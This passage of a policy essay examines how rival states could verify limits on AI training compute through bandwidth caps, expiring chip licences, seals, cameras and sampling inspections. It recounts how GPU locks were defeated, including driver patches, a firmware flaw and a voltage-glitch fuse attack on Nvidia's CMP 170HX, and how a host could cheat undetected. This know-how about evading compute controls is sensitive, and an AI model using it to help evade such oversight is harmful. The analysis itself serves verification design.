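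A cap of 1 megabit a second is a tenth of the lowest bandwidth in the table. Reaching 10^25 FLOP under it would presumably cost the host more than the $2.79 billion given for 10 megabits, but the simulator's published results don't include a figure. There is reason to doubt even the 10-megabit estimate. No design in the table goes more than 61 steps between exchanges, and the 10-megabit design exchanges data every four steps even though this leaves its chips waiting. The simulator evidently assumes that long gaps between exchanges make training much less efficient when there are many copies. Douillard and colleagues found that gaps of 500 steps did almost no harm, but they used only eight workers and a tiny model. If large models behave more like theirs, training at low bandwidth will be much cheaper than the table suggests.

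Rahman acknowledges that the simulator's main factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and that it extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers these extensions mostly pessimistic about distributed training, and researchers are actively trying to reduce the largest penalty. *SPICE* (November 2026) describes a method in which each machine exchanges fewer values with more of the others. This trained better models than sending more values to fewer machines, and it limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

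Nodes in most of these designs also have more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI added the memory limit to its draft in response, as its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains.

Rahman concludes that bandwidth caps would do little against a state, because nobody can keep fast internet connections away from sites that the verifier does not know about. That problem does not apply to exempted pods, because inspectors know where they are and can measure and seal the only connection that leaves each one. For declared machines, the table gives some support for a cap, provided it is far below ordinary internet speeds. A limit of 100 megabits a second would be almost useless, but a limit of 10 might be expensive to overcome.

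### Reinforcement learning

All these results concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Rahman studied it because it is the hardest kind of training to spread over many sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because the model's attempts at a task are inference.

Inference's share of the computation depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so inference is a quarter of the computation if the developer trains on every attempt. If the developer trains only on the most useful attempt in every 16, inference is 32 operations out of 38, or 84 percent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* cites an experiment in which results began to get worse at about that level of selection. Inference probably takes an even larger share of chip time,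 because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

Capped pods can do this part of the work at full speed, because finished attempts are text and any cap that permits inference has to let text through. The cap slows only the delivery of new weights to the pods. If the host could send only the changes since the last version, compressed as in Covenant-72B, an update to Llama 3.1 405B would take about a day at 1 megabit a second, instead of 75 days for a full copy. In current practice, the weights change every few minutes. The essay argues that delays of several hours would probably do little harm, and that the normal interval between updates is growing because attempts at long tasks take longer to finish. Nobody seems to have shown that a delay of a day is tolerable for a large model.

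A single pod of 128 H100s could also reach the draft agreement's ceiling on post-training in nine days without sending any data out, as long as the model's training state fits in memory, so no bandwidth cap can enforce that ceiling.

The essay's broader objection is that a large fleet of capped inference machines could generate attempts for a small uncapped cluster to train on. In response, it proposes verifying what the inference machines are doing, for instance by accounting for more than 95 percent of their computation or by recomputing a sample of their outputs very accurately. It estimates that measures this strong could delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough and AI was not yet speeding up research.

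A military with exempted machines would refuse such checks, so the verifier would have to rely on preventing the host from obtaining uncapped chips, or on a limit on total operations, which would also count the attempts.

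## Limiting total operations with expiring licences

The usual proposal for limiting total operations is offline licensing. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described it in 2024, in the same report that covers fixed sets. A chip works only while it has a licence, a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computing. Once the chip has used up that amount, it slows down or stops until its owner loads a new licence. RAND intended licensing to make some chips safe enough to exempt from export controls, but it could also limit an exempted pool.

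A licensed chip needs a meter and some way to restrict itself when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists several things the meter could measure, including arithmetic operations, running time, energy, and data sent to memory or to other chips.

### How a chip uses up a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an expiring-licence scheme for existing chips. The scheme puts the licence check in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

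1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence with its own identity number, the issuer's digital signature, and a serial number higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If there is one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
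5. It subtracts from the allowance as it runs. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

The meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can track them and they closely follow running time. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run an H100 for about a week. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that owners could then install the firmware on chips they already had. The firmware would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining in its gaming cards, because it does not have to recognise what the chip is doing. Users later defeated Nvidia's limit.

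Clock cycles give only an upper limit on what a chip has computed. An idle chip with its clock running uses up its licence as fast as a busy one, which is awkward for a military that keeps machines ready for a crisis. Switching the chip off doesn't help, because in this design it then loses the rest of its current licence.

### What each side has to trust

The verifier has to trust the counter. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that these counters exist for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they differ, though a fault could then stop an honest owner's chip. A secure enclosure could also protect the counter.

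The chip also needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot erase. If the record were kept in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier state and reuse a licence. Petrie prefers tiny fuses that the chip burns permanently, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days.

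Old firmware is another weakness, because it contains no licence check and the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. Chips usually guard against this by storing a version number that can only increase and rejecting any firmware older than that. This check does not block a flawed release that is new enough to pass. A host that never installs the fix can exploit the flaw indefinitely, so inspectors would need proof of which versions each chip will accept.

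The licensing scheme depends on keeping two keys secret. Anyone with the issuer's key can create unlimited licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's key can sign firmware that ignores licences. The manufacturer's key is a particular problem between rival states. China would have to trust an American manufacturer not to sign special firmware for the American military. If the Chinese military used American chips, it would also have to trust the same company not to sabotage them.

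Petrie concedes that someone with physical access could defeat the firmware version, but expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A state might still manage it, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate licence checks into each new chip. Each check controls a small but essential operation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the checks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand checks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of an H100.

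Even this design mainly targets a secret private project with a billion dollars, and Petrie treats an open attack by a state as a more ambitious case. The owner of an exempted pool could mount such an attack as soon as it left the agreement. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for wide deployment.

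### The budget of an inference fleet

A perfect meter would still leave the question of how much computing to allow. Suppose an H100 averages 40 percent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is a reasonable figure for training. DeepSeek's H800s reached 43.7 percent, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations a second per H100, or 56 percent. At 40 percent, 16 chips need about five years to reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. (The earlier figure of two years assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent.)

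A military with 10,000 H100s that do nothing but inference would, at the same rate, use

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

The licences for that fleet would allow about 130 times the ceiling. The table shows how long the fleet would take to match the computation used in some known training runs. Scher and colleagues give the figure for DeepSeek-R1, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the one for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s.

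| Training run | FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The draft agreement's ceiling | 10^24 | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| Llama 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years |

Chips usually do less arithmetic per second during inference than during training because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. A meter that counted operations instead of clock cycles could therefore allow a smaller budget. But even at 10 percent of top speed, the fleet would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, 30 times the ceiling.

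This is a general problem, because heavy use of a model takes more computation than training it. Inference takes a third as many operations per token as training, so an agency that has processed three times as many tokens as the model was trained on has used enough computation to train it again. A budget below 10^24 FLOP a year for the whole pool would keep only about 80 H100s busy. Operation limits alone can't distinguish a large inference service from a forbidden training run, so they need to be combined with a limit on cluster size.

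### Budgets for pods, and slower chips

An issuer could give each pod its own budget. A pod of 16 H100s would get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. That is a fifth of the ceiling and enough to run all its chips at the assumed rate. A host could have one pod train a model until its budget ran out and then pass the model to another pod, but this would be no faster than a single pod working continuously.

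The number of chips in a pod already limits how much it can compute in a year, so the budget adds little while the pods stay separate. Its main advantage is making chips harder to steal or divert, because the issuer can stop renewing the licences of any chips that inspectors find missing. A licence might also name the chips allowed to work together, although O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner would securely replace a broken chip.

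A more selective budget would count the data that leaves each pod. In the Llama example, 128 chips produce about 17 kilobytes of text a second, or 540 gigabytes a year, which is less than one uncompressed gradient for the same model. With Covenant-72B's compression, 540 gigabytes would be enough for about 48 exchanges of updates, whereas training Covenant-72B took about 6,200 in three months. The margin is smaller for newer systems. A rack running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed could need 44 terabytes a year, enough for about 2,400 compressed updates. This budget would allow short bursts that a fixed bandwidth limit would block, but the meter would have to distinguish traffic leaving the pod from the much heavier traffic inside it.

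Another option is to limit how fast each chip can calculate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which two include limits on speed or numerical precision and three include offline licensing. If every chip ran at a tenth of its normal speed, 16 H100s would need 50 years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but 10,000 working together could still pass it in a month. Text generation would slow down less than training because it depends more on memory speed, but the chips would take much longer to read long documents or large images. A precision limit would have to be severe, since DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

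### The fear of an off-switch

A military has reason to refuse licensed chips. Suppose its air defenses or its translation of intercepted messages depended on computers that needed a new licence every week, and a rival had a say in issuing the licences. The rival could stop those computers in a crisis by withholding its signature, and the threat of this would give it leverage even if it never did so.

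Koopmanschap and Barten find kill switches in four of their eight proposals, but supporters of hardware controls often distance themselves from the idea. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a much milder measure that would only check chips' locations, also insists that its proposal "would NOT create a kill switch".

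As CNAS says, an issuer cannot send an "off" signal to a chip with an offline licence. But the issuer can decline to renew the licence, and Petrie presents this as one of the system's benefits. For a military at war, non-renewal differs from an "off" signal only in how long the chips keep working.

Accidents and attacks could also stop the chips from working. In Petrie's embedded design, every allowance drops to zero when the chip loses power. Each check then generates a new random number, and the issuer has to sign a licence that matches it. A missile strike on a power station could therefore leave a data center waiting for approval from abroad even after the electricity returned. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's key, the chips would never work again. Petrie's remedies include keeping backup copies of the key in several places and using satellite links or couriers to deliver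 licences when the network fails.

The embedded design also needs about 10 kilobytes of data from the chip for each request. Petrie acknowledges that this may worry the owners of air-gapped data centers, who avoid outside network connections for fear of leaks. The firmware design is easier to accept in this respect because the issuer needs only a list of chip identity numbers, and staff can bring the licences in.

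### Long licences, national reserves and simple meters

The simplest concession is to make licences last longer. Petrie suggests several days, enough to repair a broken connection, but a military would probably want months. If a fleet of 10,000 H100s broke the agreement with 90 days left on its licences, it could do 3 × 10^25 FLOP before they expired, or three-quarters of the Llama 3 run. Even a week would be enough to reach twice the draft's ceiling. Almost no military would accept a licence short enough to enforce that ceiling on a large connected fleet. Separate pods of 16 chips make long licences much safer, since one pod could add only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model in a year.

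A host could also keep reserve licences under seal in its own country. Inspectors would check the seals, and each chip's record of used serial numbers would show whether the host had secretly used a copy. The military could then keep working through a crisis without anyone's permission, but other states would get only a warning that it had opened the reserve and could not stop the chips until the reserve ran out. The firmware design allows this because a chip can store licences in advance, but the main embedded design does not, because nobody can sign a licence for a random number that does not exist yet. Petrie describes a variant that uses a predictable counter instead, which might make reserves possible.

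Several parties could share the power to issue licences. If both rivals must sign, each can shut down the other's chips by refusing, but a host can license itself if either signature is enough. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of approved issuers, such as two out of three. With a neutral country as the third issuer, a host could renew its licences over its rival's objection, but the host would depend on that country staying neutral in a war.

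The last option is a meter that never stops the chip. Intel already sells server processors with something similar, as part of its On Demand service, which lets customers unlock extra features with licences. Intel (2022) describes a meter that keeps a constantly increasing count of how long the processor has been switched on, plus counts for individual features. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reports that version 6.2 of the Linux operating system added support for reading the meter. Intel designed the meter for billing, so it would need much stronger protection against a state.

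An ordinary electricity meter with mechanical dials would let inspectors estimate total operations without trusting the chip. H100s drawing 700 watts each and running at 40 percent of their top speed use about 490 megawatt-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, excluding cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more work with the same energy, so inspectors would have to revise the conversion for each generation. They could read the meter once a year without learning which days had been busy, but the reading for a large fleet would be similar whether it had run inference or trained a model. If a small pod exceeded its allowance, inspectors would find out only after it had done the work.

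## Graphics cards with locked functions, and how the locks fared

An expiring licence, like any other limit inside a chip, is useful only if the owner cannot remove it. Graphics cards offer some evidence on whether such limits hold, because manufacturers often sell capable chips with functions switched off. Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that a manufacturer may disable a chip's faulty parts so that it can still sell the chip as a cheaper model. It may also disable working parts so that customers who need them have to buy a more expensive card.

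The limit can be in the driver (the software on the owner's computer that controls the card), the card's signed firmware, fuses that the manufacturer burns at the factory, or the circuit board, which may lack a part that a function needs.

### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060, a gaming card, would run slowly when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the limiter as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

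The limit on the GeForce RTX 3060's mining hash rate lasted about a month. On 16 March, bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported that Nvidia had released a driver for software developers that accidentally removed the limit. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* treats this as proof that software security is only as strong as its weakest link, which in this case was Nvidia itself.

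Nvidia then put a revised limiter on every card in the series except the RTX 3090. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered 70 percent of full speed in August 2021 and full speed on all but two models in May 2022. Those two models had a third version of the limiter, which held them to about half speed until NiceHash recovered 90 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

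About two weeks after the full unlock, Nvidia released a driver that blocked it. One RTX 3060 managed 25 million mining attempts a second with the new driver and 46 million with the old one. But owners could go back to the old driver, as Mui points out in *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series*. Later in 2022, when Ethereum no longer used mining, Nvidia's drivers stopped applying the limit.

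A cap would not have to recognise particular programs, but one in a driver would have the same weakness, because it would work only while the owner chose to run that driver.

### Direct transfer between gaming cards

When several cards run one model together, they exchange data constantly. Peer-to-peer transfer lets each card read and write the others' memory directly. Without it, the data has to pass through the computer's main processor and memory, which is slower.

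Nvidia does not enable peer-to-peer transfer on the RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022. McLeod (2026), in *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs*, found the same restriction on the RTX 3090 and traced it to the driver. In McLeod's experience, the hardware supports the function well. McLeod says Nvidia blocks it to sell more professional cards.

Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its Linux driver, so owners could edit out the restriction. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one user mentions switching to a modified driver from tinygrad, an AI software project. *Why bother with NCCL P2P?* (2025) documents a working modification for the RTX 4090, so the restriction lasted at most two and a half years.

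The benefit of editing the driver to allow direct transfers between cards varied widely. McLeod got 15 to 50 percent more output from a language model on two RTX 3090s. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports a gain of only 2.7 percent on two newer cards, though from a single test. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and a driver edit cannot add it, so even direct transfers have to use the computer's ordinary connections.

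Of the four examples, this one is the most like a bandwidth cap, and its restriction was mild. Even a 50 percent gain means the restriction had slowed the work by a factor of only 1.5.

### The CMP 170HX mining card

The CMP 170HX is the most informative case because Nvidia limited it in several layers at once. It came out in September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp, and contains the same chip as the A100. Nvidia sold it only for mining and restricted nearly everything that mining did not need. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review with tests from 2023, describes most of the restrictions:

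- **Arithmetic.** The card could do only 0.39 trillion operations a second with the standard instruction for multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers, about 1/64 of what its active circuits should manage.
- **Memory.** Programs could use 8 gigabytes on one version of the card and 10 on the other, although the chip's package held several times as much.
- **Links.** The card had no NVLink, and its connection to the computer carried about 0.85 gigabytes a second. The chip used an old, slow version of the connection standard. Nvidia had also left small parts off the board, so only four of the 16 data lanes worked.

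Nvidia had also switched off 58 of the chip's 128 blocks of processing cores. An A100 has 108 in use.

These limits worked well against ordinary owners. In *CMP 90HX for non-FP32 workloads*, lukash used a related card for a volunteer science project and got 3 to 6 percent of the output of a gaming card that reportedly has the same chip.

The reviewer partly bypassed the arithmetic limit without breaking the lock. Nvidia had slowed the combined multiply-and-add instruction far more than separate multiplication and addition, so a program that avoided the combined instruction ran up to 16 times as fast. One fluid simulation then reached 90 percent of an A100's speed. Few users could rewrite their software like this, but a state could, so a cap on arithmetic has to cover every instruction that could do the same work.

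The review called it unlikely that anyone would bypass the limits by changing the firmware, because the firmware needed Nvidia's signature. That assessment held until June 2026, when Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a flaw in the chip's security processor. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) explains that the fuses only recorded the limits, while signed firmware read the fuses and enforced them. Pry could therefore override the limits in software, without the signing key and without opening the card.

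By August a free program was restoring 64 gigabytes on the 8-gigabyte cards and 40 on the others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. Users in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, report that the card's price rose from about $200 to more than $1,000. In measurements posted there, the unlocked card performed 12.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second, 32 times the locked speed, but arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers was still slow.

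The slow connection also remained, and its effect depended on how users divided a model between cards. Two cards using tensor parallelism read input less than half as fast as one card, but eight cards using pipeline parallelism ran a 744-billion-weight model at 30 tokens a second. The limit therefore blocked only tensor parallelism. It was also very loose for a treaty, at about 8,000 times the 1 megabit a second proposed between pods.

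### When the fuses failed

In November 2026 a hardware researcher who writes as Kate changed the fuses themselves, using an electrical attack on the part of the chip that controls them (Kate, 2026, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*). After the attack, nine of ten cards had 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the tenth had 64. They also had 120 to 126 active core blocks, more than a real A100, and two of the cards could communicate over NVLink. A modified card was 18 percent faster than an A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, though Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that this result comes from a single benchmark.

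*An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at $8 to $10. According to Ernicke, the work involves soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts. A mistake can destroy the card. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have since reproduced the result.

Kate blames a design error that meant burning more fuses could remove restrictions. On a secure chip, each additional burnt fuse should add a restriction, because nobody can cheaply restore a burnt fuse. Another researcher had independently found the same weakness, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find. It is unknown whether the attack would also restore the links of the A800, the export version of the A100.

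A chip that followed Kate's rule would resist this attack, but Pry's method would still be a threat because it left the fuses unchanged. A fuse limits a chip only if some other part reads it and enforces the limit, and if that part is firmware, the limit is only as secure as the firmware.

### Cards rebuilt with more memory

Within about three years of the RTX 4090's release, workshops in China were selling the card with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. Nvidia sells the same chip design with 48 gigabytes in a professional card, so the limit was in the board and its memory chips, which a workshop with the right tools can replace. Some rebuilders change more than the memory. *Reviewer tests 'RTX 4080M' desktop graphics card powered by salvaged laptop silicon* (Nasir, 2026) covers a desktop card, at roughly $400, whose maker had taken the main chip from a laptop.

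Data-center accelerators would be much harder to rebuild this way. Their memory is in the same package as the processor rather than on the circuit board, so adding more would take a packaging factory's specialised equipment. The CMP 170HX gained memory only because Nvidia had left the extra memory in the package.

### Which layers lasted

| Layer | Example | How long the limit lasted | What owners recovered |
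|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, with checks in firmware and chip | Mining limiter | 1 month, then until 15 months after the announcement | Full mining speed on most cards |
| Driver | Peer-to-peer transfer on the RTX 4090 | At most two and a half years | Direct transfer, but no faster link |
| Signed firmware | CMP 170HX | 4 years 9 months | Up to 64 gigabytes and most of the arithmetic |
| Fuses | CMP 170HX | 5 years 2 months | Up to 80 gigabytes, all working cores and NVLink |
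| Circuit board | Memory of the RTX 4090 | At most about three years | Twice the memory |

Driver limits were the first to be defeated, and ordinary workshops could undo limits in the board. The parts Nvidia left off the CMP 170HX's board were easy to add. The reviewer pointed out this repair in 2023, and some owners in the forum thread now have cards with all 16 lanes.

The firmware and fuse limits lasted for years, but this is weak evidence of their strength, because hardly anyone had a reason to attack a mining card for most of that time. The attacks came when AI users were short of memory, and the two limits were defeated only five months apart. The examples are also a biased sample, because locks that hold are seldom reported. They show that determined people can break each kind of limit, but not how often such limits fail.

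These owners reactivated disabled cores and memory and soldered on parts sold in shops. None of them recovered anything that was missing from the silicon, and nobody gave an RTX 5090 an NVLink connection. Whether a cap holds depends less on which layer contains the limit than on whether the owner already has the missing part or can easily get it.

### Where to put the cap in an exempted pool

A state has far more resources than these hobbyists. It can employ chip engineers, destroy hundreds of accelerators in experiments and perhaps obtain a manufacturer's secrets. Kate informed Nvidia and then published, but a state would keep any success secret, so inspectors might trust a lock for years after a host had learned to open it.

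To cheat in secret, a state has to modify many chips without inspectors noticing. Suppose the fuse attack took a day per chip on average. A state with 10,000 accelerators and 100 workbenches would need 100 days, and every chip would be handled by someone who might talk. The delay and the risk of a leak are a real obstacle to secret cheating, but a weak one for a state that has already expelled the inspectors. A software attack avoids the delay because one program can unlock all the chips.

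Software attacks are also harder to catch afterwards. Popular AI notes that the software unlock on the CMP 170HX is reversible, while the change to the fuses is permanent. A host could remove a firmware limit after one inspection and restore it before the next. If it had altered the fuses instead, inspectors testing a sample of chips with their own software might still find the extra memory or cores months later.

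A verifier estimating what an exempted pool can do should therefore give almost no weight to limits in drivers and firmware. Fuses are useful as a second barrier if they can only add restrictions and fixed circuits enforce those restrictions. A memory cap should rely on packages that contain less memory rather than on a setting that hides some of it.

A bandwidth cap cannot be built into the accelerators alone. Chips in a pod need fast links to each other to run large models, so they must contain working circuits for those links. If a fuse or firmware setting kept those circuits from reaching other pods, the host would still own everything needed to connect the pods. RAND's fixed sets would be better for new hardware because they could leave out the outward connections.

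For accelerators that militaries already own, the best place for the cap is the edge of the pod, where Scher and Thiergart put it. The slow network equipment that imposes the cap is as easy to replace as a part on a circuit board, but unlike a lock inside the chip, inspectors can see and measure it. Its security therefore depends on seals and repeated visits.

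## Inspecting and sealing capped accelerators

Inspectors who are not allowed to look at programs or files must confirm that each pod contains only the hardware its owner declared, and that data can leave the pod only through the limiter. They must then make sure this stays true until their next visit. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because neither task needs new technology. Showing that nothing is hidden is harder, especially when the site's owner wants to keep almost everything else secret.

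### Counting chips and tracing cables

Before a visit, the host would give the inspectors a cabling diagram and a list of its accelerators showing the type, serial number and pod of each. The inspectors would count the chips and compare them with the list. A missing chip may be in use at a secret site, while an extra one makes a pod larger than the agreement allows.

A matching serial number is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because a host could copy it onto another chip. A secret key stored inside the chip is better proof, but someone with physical access may be able to extract it. A physically unclonable function avoids storing a key by measuring tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, describes a related way to recognise GPUs by their hardware fingerprints, which correctly re-identified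 up to 100 percent of them in small tests. Inspectors would probably have to run a program on each chip to take its fingerprint, so a military might agree only after erasing the chip's memory and disconnecting it from everything else.

Inspectors can also check the count by measuring power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a pod of 16 would need about 21 kilowatts at full load. A pod that draws 30 kilowatts probably contains undeclared chips. The comparison is less reliable at a site that mixes several generations of chips or runs other computers from the same supply.

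The inspectors would then have to follow every data cable that leaves a pod and confirm that it ends at the limiter. These cables can belong to several networks. Accelerators usually exchange results over one, read stored data over another, and receive requests over a third, and staff often have a separate one for maintenance. In the earlier note on network taps, Cankaya explains that copper links seldom run further than three to five metres and that longer ones use optical fibre, so a fibre coming out of a pod deserves particular attention.

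Some data centers run several networks through shared switches and use software to control where the data can go. Cankaya prefers physically separate networks, because the location of a wire is better evidence of where data can go than the address labels on the data. Inspectors cannot examine the software in an exempted pod, so separate wiring is nearly a requirement there.

To test the limiter, inspectors send their own data through it in each direction and record the highest speed. They check the position of any switch that lets the owner load models faster, and close unused sockets with sealed plugs. Scher and Thiergart also want the verifier to monitor the supply chain for approved network equipment, because someone could alter a slow cable to make it faster.

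### Hidden radios

A radio inside a pod would bypass the limiter. Scher and Thiergart worry about radio links of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone. That is 500 times the proposed limit and nearly five times what each pod would need in the low-communication run they used to set the limit, so one radio of that speed per pod could remove the slowdown entirely.

A Faraday cage, a closed box of metal sheet or mesh, blocks radio signals. A radio wave that hits the cage moves charges in the metal, whose field cancels most of the wave on the other side. Any gap has to be much narrower than the wavelength, which is about nine centimetres for a common 5G frequency and about one centimetre for the fastest 5G bands. Air can enter through a fine metal honeycomb. Power cables need filters, because a wire can carry a radio signal out. Inspectors still have to trace the cables, because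 an optical fibre can carry data out through a hole too small to weaken the cage.

Inspectors can test a cage without learning anything about the workload by putting a transmitter inside and a receiver outside, then measuring how much of the signal gets through. Militaries already use shielded rooms to keep secrets from leaking by radio, so the request would be familiar. Each pod needs its own cage, because pods in the same room could still reach each other if only the building were shielded. A fleet of 10,000 chips would need 625 cages for pods of 16, or 79 for pods of 128.

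*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper on how rival states can check each other's AI computers, proposes adding sensors that monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. The verifier installs the sensors, both sides check them, and they send the verifier only an alarm.

### How many units to examine

A speed test shows only how a limiter behaves during the test, and a hidden circuit could make the limiter faster later. To look for such a circuit, engineers would X-ray the limiter or take it apart and study it under a microscope. They might examine accelerators in the same way for added radios or undeclared memory. This work is slow and often destroys the part, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

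If the host has altered a share p of its units and inspectors pick n at random, the probability that they pick at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of units are altered and inspectors examine 300, their chance of finding at least one altered unit is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The table shows how many units they must examine for a 95 percent chance.

| Share altered | Sample from a very large fleet | Sample from a fleet of 10,000 |
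|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 294 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,500 |

In a very large fleet, if the share of altered units is ten times smaller, inspectors need a sample about ten times larger to have the same chance of finding one. In a fleet of 10,000 with a single altered unit, they would have to examine nearly every unit.

The share of altered limiters that inspectors need to be able to detect depends on what the host wants to do. Suppose the host has 10,000 H100s in 625 pods of 16. Under the draft agreement's efficiency assumptions, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy all of them for more than a year and a half, so the host would have to alter most of the limiters. If it had altered half, inspectors would have a 97 percent chance of finding an altered one by examining five. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to protect. Four pods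 working together could reach it in six months, and inspectors would have to examine 329 of the 625 limiters for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the four altered ones.

These figures assume that an examination always reveals an alteration. If it reveals one only half the time, the sample needed when 1 percent of units are altered doubles to about 600. Repeated visits help as long as the alterations stay in place. In a large fleet, three visits that examine 100 units each are as likely to find an alteration as one visit that examines 300. Inspectors should choose the units only after arriving, so that the host cannot prepare those units in advance.

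A military may refuse to let a used accelerator leave the building, in case it retains traces of secret data. The military could instead offer chips for sampling on delivery, before they have processed anything, and use seals and cameras to show that nobody altered the rest afterwards. Secrecy is less of a concern for limiters that handle only encrypted data.

### Seals, cameras and repairs

Inspectors seal the pod's doors, the limiter and the plugs in unused sockets before they leave. Each seal shows damage if someone opens it, though it does not keep anyone out. It also has a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern of particles. Inspectors photograph the pattern and check the seal against the photograph on the next visit.

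Cameras monitor the hardware between inspections. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras, rather than use the host's, and aim them at the chips and connections. They also suggest jointly monitored gates, an idea from the START nuclear treaty, where inspectors can check equipment that enters or leaves.

Cankaya considers complete protection against a highly capable state unlikely in the near future, if ever, and so proposes not relying on seals alone. Guards, cameras or sensors would watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, recording who enters the data center and which devices each person touches. Inspectors would check a random sample of the seals.

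Sealing pods makes broken chips harder to replace. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run used about 16,000 H100s. At its rate of interruptions, a fleet of 10,000 would have about five a day, or nearly three a year in each pod of 16, though many faults need no physical repair. Inspectors cannot attend every fault, so the owner could keep sealed spares inside each pod or leave a broken chip switched off until the next inspection. In an emergency, staff could open the pod in front of the camera and keep the removed parts for the inspectors.

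Seals also break by accident. Cankaya warns that a host may pass off a violation as a malfunction, and that a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. The working paper proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, under which the host discloses progressively more until the cause is clear. At an exempted site, these disclosures must not reveal the workload. One possible last step is to switch off the pod until inspectors have replaced and resealed its equipment.

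Imperfect checks can deter secret cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A check that detects cheating half the time is therefore enough if the host would lose more than twice its expected gain when caught. The rule does not apply to a host that no longer cares about getting caught.

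### A cap inside a sealed accelerator

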